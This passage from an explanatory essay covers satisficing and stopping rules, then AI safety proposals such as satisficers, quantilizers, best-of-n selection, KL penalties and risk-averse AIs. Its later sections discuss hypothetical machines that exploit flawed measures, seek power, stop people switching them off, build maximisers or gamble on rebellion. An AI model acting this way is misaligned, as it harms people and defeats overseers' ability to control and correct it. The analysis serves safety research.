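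The students accepted less when the sums were longer, which makes sense if longer sums take more effort. But they also held out for more when there were more sums, even though the reservation value doesn't depend on the number of options. In the first version, they held out for about $10 when there were ten short sums on the screen and $16 when there were forty. Given how the values were distributed, $10 is the best stopping level if the effort of working out another sum is worth 32 cents, and $16 is the best only if it is worth about 6 cents. The sums were equally hard in both cases, so the students can't have been optimising in both.

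Errors in arithmetic don't explain the losses well. Simulated students who checked every sum but made mistakes missed the best of forty long sums 44% of the time, while the real students in the second version missed it 81% of the time. Search order also mattered. About half the students worked down from the top of the screen, and they did worse when the best sum was near the bottom. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure, and likewise found that people were good at picking the best of the items they had looked at.

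The dollar losses overstate what the students lost by stopping, because they leave out the effort saved. Checking forty long sums takes 280 additions and subtractions, and a student might reasonably give up $7 to avoid that. Still, the students don't seem to have fine-tuned their stopping rule. In the second version, later selections were less and less likely to count, so the best policy was to accept lower values as time passed. The researchers found little sign that anyone did this, and suggest that the students were using a rule of thumb that works adequately in many settings, as Simon had proposed.

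### A level set from the first few options

People looking for a flat or a spouse can't see beforehand how good each option will be, and they may be unable to go back to one they passed over. Todd and Miller, in *From Pride and Prejudice to Persuasion*, tell the story of the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who considered several women before he remarried in 1613. His friends urged him to choose the fourth, who had high status and a tempting dowry, but she turned him down for having kept her waiting. He married the fifth, whom he had preferred anyway.

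The standard mathematical model of when to stop searching is the secretary problem. A known number of options, *N*, appear in random order, and the chooser must accept or reject each one on the spot. She can rank the options she has seen but knows nothing about the rest, and she wants the best of all *N*. Her best policy is to reject the first *k* and then take the first one that is better than all of them, which makes the best of those *k* her aspiration level.

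To find *k*, suppose the best option is in position *t*, after the sample. She gets it only if nothing tempted her earlier, which means that the best of the *t* − 1 options before it was in the sample. The chance of that is *k*/(*t* − 1). Averaging over all the positions the best option might be in, her chance of success is

(*k*/*N*) × [1/*k* + 1/(*k* + 1) + … + 1/(*N* − 1)].

For large *N*, this is highest when *k* is about 37% of *N*, and the chance of success is then also about 37%.

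But she may care more about doing well on average than about getting the best option. *Searching for the next best mate* reports simulations in which simple rules called "Take the Next Best" beat the 37% rule on several measures. According to *Satisficing*, Todd and Miller found that other goals, such as a high average value, require less searching than finding the best option does. They suggest this may be why people in experiments search less than they would under the 37% rule.

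The difference is easy to calculate for 100 options with values spread evenly between 0 and 100. A chooser who finds nothing better than her sample has to take the last option.

| Options passed over first | Chance of getting the best | Average value | Average number seen | Chance of reaching the last option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 86.0 | 14 | 3% |
| 9 | 22% | 90.5 | 31 | 9% |
| 20 | 33% | 87.6 | 53 | 20% |
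| 37 | 37% | 80.2 | 74 | 37% |

The 37% rule gives the best chance of finding the best option, but a sample of nine gives an average value ten points higher and takes less than half as long. The last column shows why. A large sample often contains the best option, so nothing afterwards can beat it and the chooser ends up with the last option, which is worth 50 on average.

If she knew how the values were distributed, she could work out a separate acceptance level for each position, as Simon did for the house seller, and average about 98. Without knowing the distribution, she averages about 7.5 points less, even with the best sample size. If one option is worth far more than all the others, though, only the chance of getting the best matters much, and the 37% rule is the right one.

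The secretary problem ignores the fact that candidates can choose too, as Kepler's fourth candidate could. *A new heuristic in mutual sequential mate search* notes that nobody has yet shown that human mate choice has an optimal strategy, so researchers compare simple rules with one another instead.

### Putting the level in the right place

Some choices come up again and again, and the chooser learns from the results. Suppose a commuter can take either of two buses to work. One is on time on 80% of days and the other on 60%, but she doesn't know this. Every day on the worse bus costs her an average of 0.2 of an on-time arrival. Her regret is the sum of these losses. In general, if *p*\* is the success rate of the best option, *p*ᵢ that of option *i*, and *n*ᵢ the average number of times she chooses option *i*,

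regret = Σ (*p*\* − *p*ᵢ)*n*ᵢ.

If she knows nothing in advance about the success rates and wants a method that works well whatever they are, her regret must keep growing, at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of days. This is because she still has to check one bus occasionally, however good the other has been.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, analyse a satisficing rule that can escape this. The rule gives each option the score

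*n*ᵢ(*E*ᵢ − *R*),

where *n*ᵢ is now the number of times the chooser has tried it, *E*ᵢ its success rate so far and *R* her aspiration level. She always takes the option with the highest score. If every option has fallen short of *R*, the scores are all negative, and an option she has rarely tried tends to come out ahead because its shortfall counts for less. If several have exceeded *R*, the rule favours those with a longer record. Eventually it settles on an option whose true success rate is above *R*, if there is one.

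With *R* = 0.7, only the better bus is good enough, so a commuter who settles on a good-enough bus has settled on the better one. By the paper's formula, her total regret is then at most 4.9 on-time arrivals, however many years she commutes.

With *R* = 0.5, both buses are good enough. If she settles on the worse one, she loses an average of 0.2 on-time arrivals a day, or 200 in 1,000 days. With *R* = 0.9, neither is good enough. The better bus's score falls by 0.1 on average each time she takes it and the worse bus's by 0.3, so she takes the better one about three times as often. She then loses an average of 0.05 on-time arrivals a day, or 50 in 1,000 days.

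Tamatsukuri and Takahashi acknowledge that their proof relies on approximations, but their simulations support it. When two options had success rates of 0.501 and 0.499, the rule almost always chose the better one after a million trials, and its regret stayed below the calculated limit. It also had less regret than three other methods when there were 100 options.

In these tests, *R* was halfway between the best and second-best success rates, which a chooser doesn't normally know. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi call this a type of "cheating". One of the three rivals had no such information, so the comparison with it isn't fair. But the result does show how valuable a small amount of information can be. The commuter only needs a number between the two buses' success rates, and doesn't need to know which bus is better or exactly how good either is.

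Other researchers keep the loss finite by counting only shortfalls below the chooser's level, as in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) and *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024). By this measure, a commuter with *R* = 0.5 loses nothing by staying on the 60% bus. But she still can't keep her loss finite by testing the buses for a while and then sticking with one for good. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* points out that the test always has a small chance of misleading her, and her losses would then keep growing forever.

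Counting only shortfalls seems too generous to satisficing when there are just two buses. It is more reasonable when the best option is out of reach. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) studies a chooser who has infinitely many options and cares more about results that come soon. Suppose one option in ten is satisfactory, one in a million is better still, and only about the next 1,000 trials matter to her. She can expect to find a satisfactory option within about ten trials, but has almost no chance of finding one of the best. If she held out for one of those, she would give up the satisfactory results and almost certainly get nothing better.

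### When a simple rule predicts better

Complex rules usually have more quantities to estimate, and with little data the estimates can be badly wrong. *Satisficing* explains this with a standard formula for the average squared error of a prediction:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far off the rule's predictions are on average, and variance is how much they change from one sample of data to another. Noise is the error that no rule can remove.

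Suppose a shop sells an average of 103 loaves a day, with a standard deviation of 20. A baker who always assumes 100 has a bias of 3 and no variance, which adds 9 to his expected squared error. A baker who averages the last *n* days has no bias but a variance of 400/*n*, which adds 40 to the error with ten days of data and 4 with 100 days. Always assuming 100 is more accurate until the second baker has about 45 days of records.

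Optimisation can require far more data than anyone has. Investors can divide their money equally among assets, or use a statistical method to calculate the best mix. According to the review, the statistical method needs about 250 years of stock-market data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and 500 years with 50. Equal division isn't satisficing, though, because it involves no search and no aspiration level.

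One of the review's examples of satisficing is a rule that marketing managers use to predict which customers will buy again. The rule counts customers as active if they have bought something within a set number of days, and as lost otherwise. Wübben and von Wangenheim set out to show that a sophisticated statistical model would do better, but the managers' rule did at least as well when they tested both on purchases in three industries, using data not used to fit the model. In a later test on 60 datasets from many fields, Artinger and colleagues found that this kind of rule also beat logistic regression and random forests (a machine-learning method), although both used more information.

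The review describes a condition under which ignoring the other information does no harm. Suppose the ideal formula gives a recent purchase a weight of 5, frequent purchases a weight of 2 and large purchases a weight of 1. The last two add up to only 3, so the recent purchase decides the prediction even when both point the other way. A rule that uses only recency then has no more bias than the full formula, and it avoids the risk of misestimating the other weights.

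Åstebro and Elhedhli studied a rule for judging new business ventures. It counts a venture's good and bad features without weighting them, and classifies the venture as promising if it has more than a set number of good features and fewer than a set number of bad ones. The rule was right about 83% of the time, compared with 79% for a linear model.

These are real advantages, but the managers stop gathering information about a customer, whereas the tenant stops looking at other flats. Even if a simple rule is the best way to judge whether a venture is promising, an investor might do better by using it on twenty ventures and backing the most promising than by backing the first that passes. According to the review, for convenience researchers tested these rules on predictions, though most could also be used for choices that depend on preferences. The people who wrote the review also ran some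 of the favourable tests, including the one with 60 datasets. Across 63 datasets, Şimşek and Buckmann found that simple rules did well when there was little data to learn from, but that their lead vanished as the samples grew.

Used-car dealers are closer to Simon's house seller. Artinger and Gigerenzer found that nearly all the dealers they studied start with a high price and cut it after a fixed time, usually by a set amount, until the car sells. Two almost identical cars on the same lot can therefore have different prices if one has been there longer. Dealers in densely populated areas with more competitors cut their prices sooner, which makes sense because a car that hasn't sold there is more likely to be overpriced. This suggests that the dealers have adapted the rule to their markets, but it doesn't show how much more or less they would earn with another rule.

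### Earning more and feeling worse

Value can also mean how satisfied people are with what they chose. Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006), in *Doing Better But Feeling Worse*, gave final-year students a questionnaire on how strongly they tend to look for the best option, and followed them through their job searches. High scorers, whom the researchers call maximisers, got starting salaries 20% higher than low scorers. But they were less satisfied with their jobs and felt worse throughout the search.

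The researchers link these results to two habits. The maximisers relied more on outside sources of information and dwelt more on the options they had and might have had. According to a British Psychological Society summary, the maximisers were also more likely to fantasise about jobs they hadn't applied for and to wish they had pursued even more jobs.

Taken at face value, stopping early cost these students about a sixth of the salary they could have had, since 100 is a sixth less than 120. But nobody randomly assigned them a way of searching. Ambition, for example, might both raise a student's score on the questionnaire and lead her into a better-paid field, where she might have earned more even if she had taken the first good offer. A higher salary also doesn't make a job better overall if the hours are longer or the work is duller.

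The lower satisfaction is just as hard to interpret. The questionnaire measures a general attitude, not the rule a student followed in her job search. One item is about whether people expect to try out many relationships before finding the perfect fit. Someone who expects this may be restless rather than thorough, and restless people may be less satisfied with any job, however they found it. The study therefore gives a student little reason to think she would be happier if she made herself stop searching sooner.

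## Whether stopping short of the maximum prevents harm

A satisficer can stop well short of the best option and still cause serious harm. An aspiration level sets the minimum score an option must reach but doesn't limit how the option reaches it. If the investment machine accepts any strategy with an estimated profit of at least $60,000, it may research companies or spread a false rumour, depending on which it considers first.

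### What an aspiration level lets through

Suppose a machine can choose from a million plans. Of these, 100,000 score at least 60, and 200 score at least 95. Half of those 200 do serious harm that the score leaves out, and all the other plans are safe. If the machine examines plans in random order and accepts the first that scores at least 60, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing a harmful plan. If it accepts only a plan that scores at least 95, the chance is 1 in 2.

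A low level therefore gives some protection, because the safe plans that reach it greatly outnumber the harmful ones. But this works only if the machine considers plans in a random order, or in one that favours safe plans. A machine that starts with the plans that look most effective could find a harmful one first, and lowering its level to 60 would then make no difference. People tend to start with familiar options, which may be why satisficing seems so safe in everyday life.

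A satisficer could reach its target level by building a maximiser. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2011 that satisficers would have no objection to becoming maximisers. Building one may be easier than finding a direct solution, just as a programmer who can't work out a railway timetable may still be able to run a program that searches for one. The satisficer could choose this plan without preferring it to others, because its rule gives it no reason to reject any plan that reaches the level.

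A modest goal doesn't prevent harm by itself. Suppose a machine has to make 100 paperclips. If it accepts any plan with a 99% chance of success, it can make them and stop. But if it maximises the probability of having 100 paperclips, it is still a maximiser, and it may keep recounting them, buy better sensors and stop people from switching it off. Simon's 1955 rule, which accepts an option only if every possible outcome is satisfactory, would be risky for a powerful machine for the same reason. The looser version in his draft, which tolerates a small chance of falling short, is safer.

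Another remedy is to give the machine an upper limit as well as a lower one. An aspiration-based agent looks for a plan whose expected result falls within a set range, say 90 to 100 paperclips. Handing the job to a maximiser would overshoot that range, so the agent would reject that plan. But a plan whose expected result is within the range can still allow extreme outcomes. A plan with a 95% chance of 100 paperclips and a 5% chance of none has an expected result of 95, and so does a plan with a 9.5-in-a-million chance of ten million. The designer still needs another way to choose among plans within the range, such as preferring those that change little else.

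### Keeping options open

Some drastic plans are useful for many different goals, because a machine that stays switched on and controls more resources can do more of almost anything. A goal can be written as a reward function, which gives each situation a number for the machine to maximise. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in simple environments with certain symmetries, the best policy for most reward functions keeps the machine switched on or keeps its options open.

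Turner and Tadepalli show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the result doesn't depend on maximising. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, a ghost kills the player if they go left, while going right leads to either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, in some order. Death is worth the most in two of the six possible orders, so a maximiser goes left in those two and right in the other four.

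A satisficer that chooses at random among the outcomes worth at least 5 always survives in the two orders where death is worth 0. In the other four, death is one of two acceptable outcomes, so the satisficer survives half the time. Averaged over all six orders, it survives two-thirds of the time, the same as the maximiser. A quantilizer that starts with equal chances for the three outcomes also survives two-thirds of the time, whatever its *q*.

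A player who ignores the values and picks an outcome at random also survives two-thirds of the time, so this result is less alarming than it may sound. It arises because more outcomes require staying alive than don't, so a player following any rule that treats outcomes alike apart from their values will tend to stay alive. Turner and Tadepalli's more general condition is that the rule is "retargetable", which roughly means that swapping the values of outcomes can change the choice from the smaller group of outcomes to the larger one.

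A machine also has to be capable enough to show the tendency. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, far more screens are visible outside the first room than inside it. If a planner maximises the value of the screen it will see after 1,000 steps, most ways of assigning values to screens lead it out of the room. DQN, an older learning algorithm, explores too poorly to ever get out, whatever the values are. Turner and Tadepalli expect the tendency to grow as training methods improve, but say their results don't prove that anyone will build machines that seek power over people.

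Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, argues that such theorems don't show that machines with many different goals would seek power to the point of disempowering humanity, as the argument for AI catastrophe requires. Leaving a room in a game is certainly far short of disempowering humanity. The theorems also count all arrangements of values equally, although designers don't choose a machine's goals at random. But the theorems do show that accepting less than the maximum isn't enough to remove the tendency to seek power.

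Defenders of quantilizers have a better answer to these results than defenders of satisficers do. The results apply to quantilizers that start by giving every plan an equal chance, but the proposal is to start from what people do. If people in a given job almost never seize control of their employer's computers, the guarantee keeps this rare for the quantilizer too, whatever its utility function. MIRI makes a similar point about seizing resources. This protection comes from the base distribution and lasts only as long as the guarantee holds.

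### Many choices in a row

The guarantee covers a single choice, but most machines would make many. According to MIRI, Taylor herself showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Risk builds up over repeated choices even when they are independent. If each action drawn from the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over 10,000 actions is about 1%. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 can raise the chance per action to up to one in 10,000, so the chance over the same number of actions could be as high as 63%.

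Combinations of actions are a bigger problem. Suppose three particular trades on three successive days would together cause a market crash, though each is harmless alone. If human traders make each of these trades one day in 1,000, and independently, they make all three in a row one time in a billion. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 can make each trade 100 times as likely, or one day in ten. It then makes all three one time in 1,000, a million times as often as people do. Over *T* separate choices, the factor can grow to

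(1/*q*)ᵀ.

Even a very mild quantilizer loses its protection when it makes many choices in a row. Suppose a machine writes a message one word at a time, always choosing from the top half of the words a person might use next. Each choice at most doubles the probability of any word, but a particular 100-word message can become 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as likely. A message can be harmful even if none of its words is harmful alone.

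If the harms from separate choices simply add up, the larger factor doesn't matter. Each day's expected hidden harm is then at most 1/*q* times what the base distribution would cause that day, so the total is also at most 1/*q* times the base distribution's total. But the designer has to know that the harms don't interact, and quantilizing was attractive because it didn't require knowing where the harm was.

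Quantilizing whole plans restores the original limit. The machine draws complete three-day plans from the base distribution and picks from the top 1% of them, so the plan that crashes the market becomes at most 100 times as likely. But good plans are much rarer than good days, because if each day's actions are independent, only one plan in a million has all three days in the top 1%.

If each day's result is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, quantilizing day by day with *q* = 0.01 averages 0.995 a day. Quantilizing three-day plans averages about 0.90 a day, and quantilizing 100-day plans only about 0.58, compared with 0.50 for the base distribution. Over a long period most plans mix good days with bad ones, so even the top 1% are only slightly better than average. The designer therefore has to choose between the full guarantee and most of the performance, and this trade-off gets worse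 as the machine runs longer.

### Where a trusted distribution would come from

*Embedded Agency* asks where "trusted" distributions would come from, and how anyone would estimate the average error under one. Records of past actions can partly answer the second question. If a designer has records of three million independent actions and none led to disaster, she can be 95% confident that the rate of disaster is below one in a million. With *q* = 0.01, the machine's rate is then below one in 10,000. But few jobs have three million records, and past actions may reveal little about new situations. A machine that acts on its own for weeks may create such situations itself.

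The base distribution has to come from something that can already do the task fairly well. If a robot instead tries to make coffee by drawing random movements for its motors, nearly every sequence leaves it twitching on the floor. To find one that makes coffee, the designer would have to set *q* so low that the guarantee would be worthless.

A very accurate model of a person causes another difficulty. Suppose the model predicts with 99.9% probability that a trader will buy the market-tracking fund, and spreads the other 0.1% over strange actions with higher estimated profits. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 keeps all of the strange actions and fills the rest of its 1% with the fund. It then takes a strange action 10% of the time and otherwise buys the fund, as an imitator almost always would. Some of the strange actions may be inspired, but others may be the model's mistakes, actions that no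 trader would take.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers prompting a generative model to describe what a good person would do. The model might instead describe someone who isn't very good but thinks they are, which fits the prompt equally well. If one sample in 200 describes such a person and their plans score highly, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could choose one of those plans half the time.

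The guarantee also depends on what kind of hidden effects are possible. Carey proves that quantilizing isn't the best choice if hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits don't. In such cases, either maximising or copying always gives the best guarantee. At the investment firm, where the traders' average hidden loss is at most $4,000, suppose no strategy can have a hidden loss of more than $50,000. The maximiser is then guaranteed at least $150,000, compared with $36,000 for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 and $33,600 for copying the traders. If losses could reach $170,000, the maximiser's guarantee would drop to $30,000, and copying the traders would be best. If neither losses nor benefits have a limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

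This last case may be the realistic one for a machine that acts freely in the world, since even ordinary actions can have enormous consequences, good and bad. Quantilizing is better suited to narrower tasks, where the main danger is an unusual action that does damage and ordinary actions rarely do much good that the measure misses.

### Lowering *q* and building successors

*Embedded Agency* also objects that as the designer lowers *q*, a quantilizer seems to perform better while the risk rises until the machine fails, possibly suddenly. At the investment firm, lowering *q* from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the average estimated profit but lowers the average true profit, because the machine spreads the rumour twice as often. A manager who saw only the estimates would think the change had worked.

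Competition would make it harder to keep *q* fixed. If disasters are rare, a firm that halves *q* will usually see a better result and no harm, and may conclude that it can safely halve *q* again. A designer could instead set *q* in advance, as *Embedded Agency* describes, by dividing the average error under the base distribution by the largest expected error she will accept. This is sound if the figure for the average error is right and nobody revises the acceptable error after a good year.

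The other objection is that a quantilizer that improves itself or builds new machines has no special reason to make its successor a quantilizer. MIRI's reply to the maximiser objection, that people would almost never hand a decision to a maximiser, helps here too, as long as it is true of the people whose behaviour the machine is quantilizing. It is probably true of cancer researchers choosing an experiment, but it is much less true of software engineers, who write and run optimising programs every day. For a machine doing their job, building an optimiser might be one of the more common actions in the base distribution, and a small *q* could lead the machine to build them routinely.

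### Three games

Carey tested quantilization in 2019 on three computer games, each with a measure of success that differed from what the designer wanted. In *Mountain Car*, the player should drive to a finish line as quickly as possible, but the measure rewarded being far to the right. In *Hopper*, a one-legged robot should stay up and move forward, but the measure rewarded leaning forward. In *Video Pinball*, the measure was the ordinary score, but the designer wanted a high score achieved without a trick that traps the ball between two bumpers.

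Maximisers learned to exploit all three measures. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers learned from recordings of people playing (901 for *Mountain Car*, 3,835 for *Hopper* and 380 for *Video Pinball*). Carey ranked the recordings by the faulty measure, kept the top fraction *q* and trained a neural network to imitate the recordings in that fraction.

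The quantilizers did better than the maximisers by the true standard in all three games. But a machine that imitated all the recordings also avoided the tricks, so it is the more useful comparison. A quantilizer did substantially better than this imitator only in *Hopper*, with *q* = 0.01, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games. The claim in Carey's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too generous.

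*Video Pinball* was the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied. One likely reason for the poor result is the shortage of recordings. The top 1% of 3,835 recordings is about 38, but the top 1% of 380 is about four, which is very little for a network to learn from. Carey ran each test with only five random starting points, and the paper is inconsistent about which values of *q* were tested. So the tests suggest that quantilizing can avoid the worst exploits, but they give little reason to expect it to beat plain imitation.

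### When a reward is corrupt

Everitt and colleagues analysed a related rule in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Their agent moves between states and observes a reward in each, but in some corrupt states the observed reward is much higher than the true one. The agent moves at random until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those whose observed reward is at least δ, goes there and stays.

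Suppose a quantilizing agent picks at random from 100 states with an observed reward of at least 0.9, and at most five of them are corrupt. In the worst case, five states have a true reward of 0 and the other 95 have exactly 0.9, so the agent's average true reward is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. A maximiser might get nothing, because the state with the highest observed reward may be corrupt. If only six states had an observed reward of at least 0.9, the quantilizing agent's average could be as low as 0.15. Quantilizing works when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, just as a low aspiration level works when options are considered in random order.

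This agent has to visit every state before it chooses, including the corrupt ones. That is harmless if it can always leave again, as the analysis assumes, but in the real world some mistakes are permanent. *Embedded Agency* describes another remedy from the same work, which is to let the agent learn about the quality of a state from other states, so that a corrupt state can't inflate its own reward. Where this is possible, it addresses the error itself, while quantilizing only limits how often the agent acts on it.

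### When more samples make the choice worse

Best-of-*n* is much easier to build than an exact quantilizer, since it only needs a model that produces answers and another that scores them. Drawing more samples raises the score of the chosen answer, but its true quality may rise and then fall.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 scores 100 but is worth nothing. The other answers have accurate scores, spread evenly from 0 to 100.

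| Samples | Chance of choosing an answer that fools the scorer | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 1% | 91 | 90 |
| 31 | 3% | 97 | 94 |
| 100 | 10% | 99 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 100 | 37 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 100 | 0 |

True quality peaks at about 31 samples. In general, if a share ε of answers fools the scorer in this way, the peak is near 1/√ε. For a scorer fooled by one answer in a million, the peak would therefore be near 1,000 samples. The average score keeps rising after the peak, so it can't be used to detect the decline in true quality.

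An exact quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would average about 94 here, compared with 90 for best-of-10. But its average also peaks, near *q* = 0.045, and then falls as *q* shrinks further. At *q* = 0.01 it averages about 90, and at *q* = 0.001 it gives only worthless answers.

True quality can keep rising as the machine draws more samples. If each score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread, half of every gain in score is a gain in true quality, however many samples the machine draws. The chosen answer is then worse than its score, but still better than one chosen from fewer samples. Quality falls only if errors are much larger or more common among the very highest scores than lower down.

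Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in language models in 2022. They treated the scores of one large model as the true standard, trained other models to predict those scores, and used the predictions to pick the best of *n* answers. They measured how far the selection had moved from the base distribution with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *P*(*a*) ln(*P*(*a*)/*B*(*a*)),

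where *P*(*a*) is the chance of choosing answer *a* after selection. This is the average logarithm of how many times likelier each chosen answer has become. For best-of-*n*, it is about ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* = √*D*, the true score, measured from its starting point, roughly followed the curve

*d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the scoring model. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting point at twice that distance. Because *D* grows so slowly with *n*, the decline can take a long time. If the peak came at 100 samples, the gain would not disappear completely until about five million.

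That is much gentler than the decline in the table, where quality has collapsed by 1,000 samples. So no single number of samples is safe for every scorer. For each one, the designer has to find where quality peaks by checking some of the chosen answers against a better standard, and this check will miss rare disasters.

### Penalising distance from the base distribution

A designer can let the machine maximise but penalise it for moving away from the base distribution, instead of cutting off the bottom of that distribution. If the penalty is proportional to *D*, the machine chooses action *a* with probability proportional to *B*(*a*)*e*^(β*U*(*a*)), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Ortega and Braun use the same formula for limited search. Such penalties are common in training language models because they fit easily into ordinary training methods.

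Penalties on the average distance from the base distribution, *D*, protect less well against rare disasters than quantilizing does. For a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01, *D* is about ln 100, or 4.6. If the base distribution causes a disaster one time in a million, the quantilizer causes it at most one time in 10,000. Another rule with the same *D* could cause it 38% of the time, by making the disaster hundreds of thousands of times as likely and hardly changing anything else. A penalty on *D* allows this if the disaster scores highly enough.

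The same weakness appears in the investment firm example. If the designer sets the penalty so that the machine spreads the rumour 10% of the time, its average estimated profit is about $58,500. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 spreads the rumour just as often and averages $86,000. The penalised machine increases the probability of the rumour by a larger factor than that of any other strategy, because the rumour scores highest. The quantilizer increases the probability of every strategy clearly above the cut-off by the same factor.

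Gao and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning, with and without a penalty for distance from the base model. The penalty didn't measurably improve true quality at any given distance, so its main effect was to limit how far training moved the model.

Quantilizers are hard to train. Carey's method of imitating the best recordings is simple, but the trained network only approximates a quantilizer. Nobody can check from a few thousand samples whether it has made some one-in-a-million action 1,000 times as likely. Picking at random from the best samples each time keeps the guarantee without any training, but the machine has to generate and score many complete plans for every decision. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, someone who worked on its *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

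### A machine that dislikes gambles

*Risk-Averse AIs* proposes changing the machine's preferences while still letting it maximise. The machine would treat resources as having diminishing marginal utility, so each extra dollar would add less utility than the one before. It would therefore choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The hope is that a machine with bad goals would then accept a modest payment for cooperating rather than take a risk to seize much more.

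How well this works depends on how quickly the utility levels off. Suppose one machine's utility is the square root of its wealth *x*, and another's is *x*/(*x* + 100). Both take the $40. Now suppose cooperating would bring each machine $1 million, a successful rebellion $1 trillion, and a failed one nothing. The first machine would rebel if its chance of success were above 0.1%, the second only if it were above 99.99%. So a machine could pass the $40 test and still gamble on a rebellion that would almost certainly fail.

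Forethought accepts that the approach won't restrain machines powerful enough to rebel with near-certain success, and intends it for earlier machines that might fail. Risk aversion helps only with risks the chooser can see. A risk-averse tenant who trusts the listings still sends a deposit for the fake flat, because she doesn't see it as a gamble. A quantilizer's limit, by contrast, also covers errors that neither the machine nor its designer has noticed.
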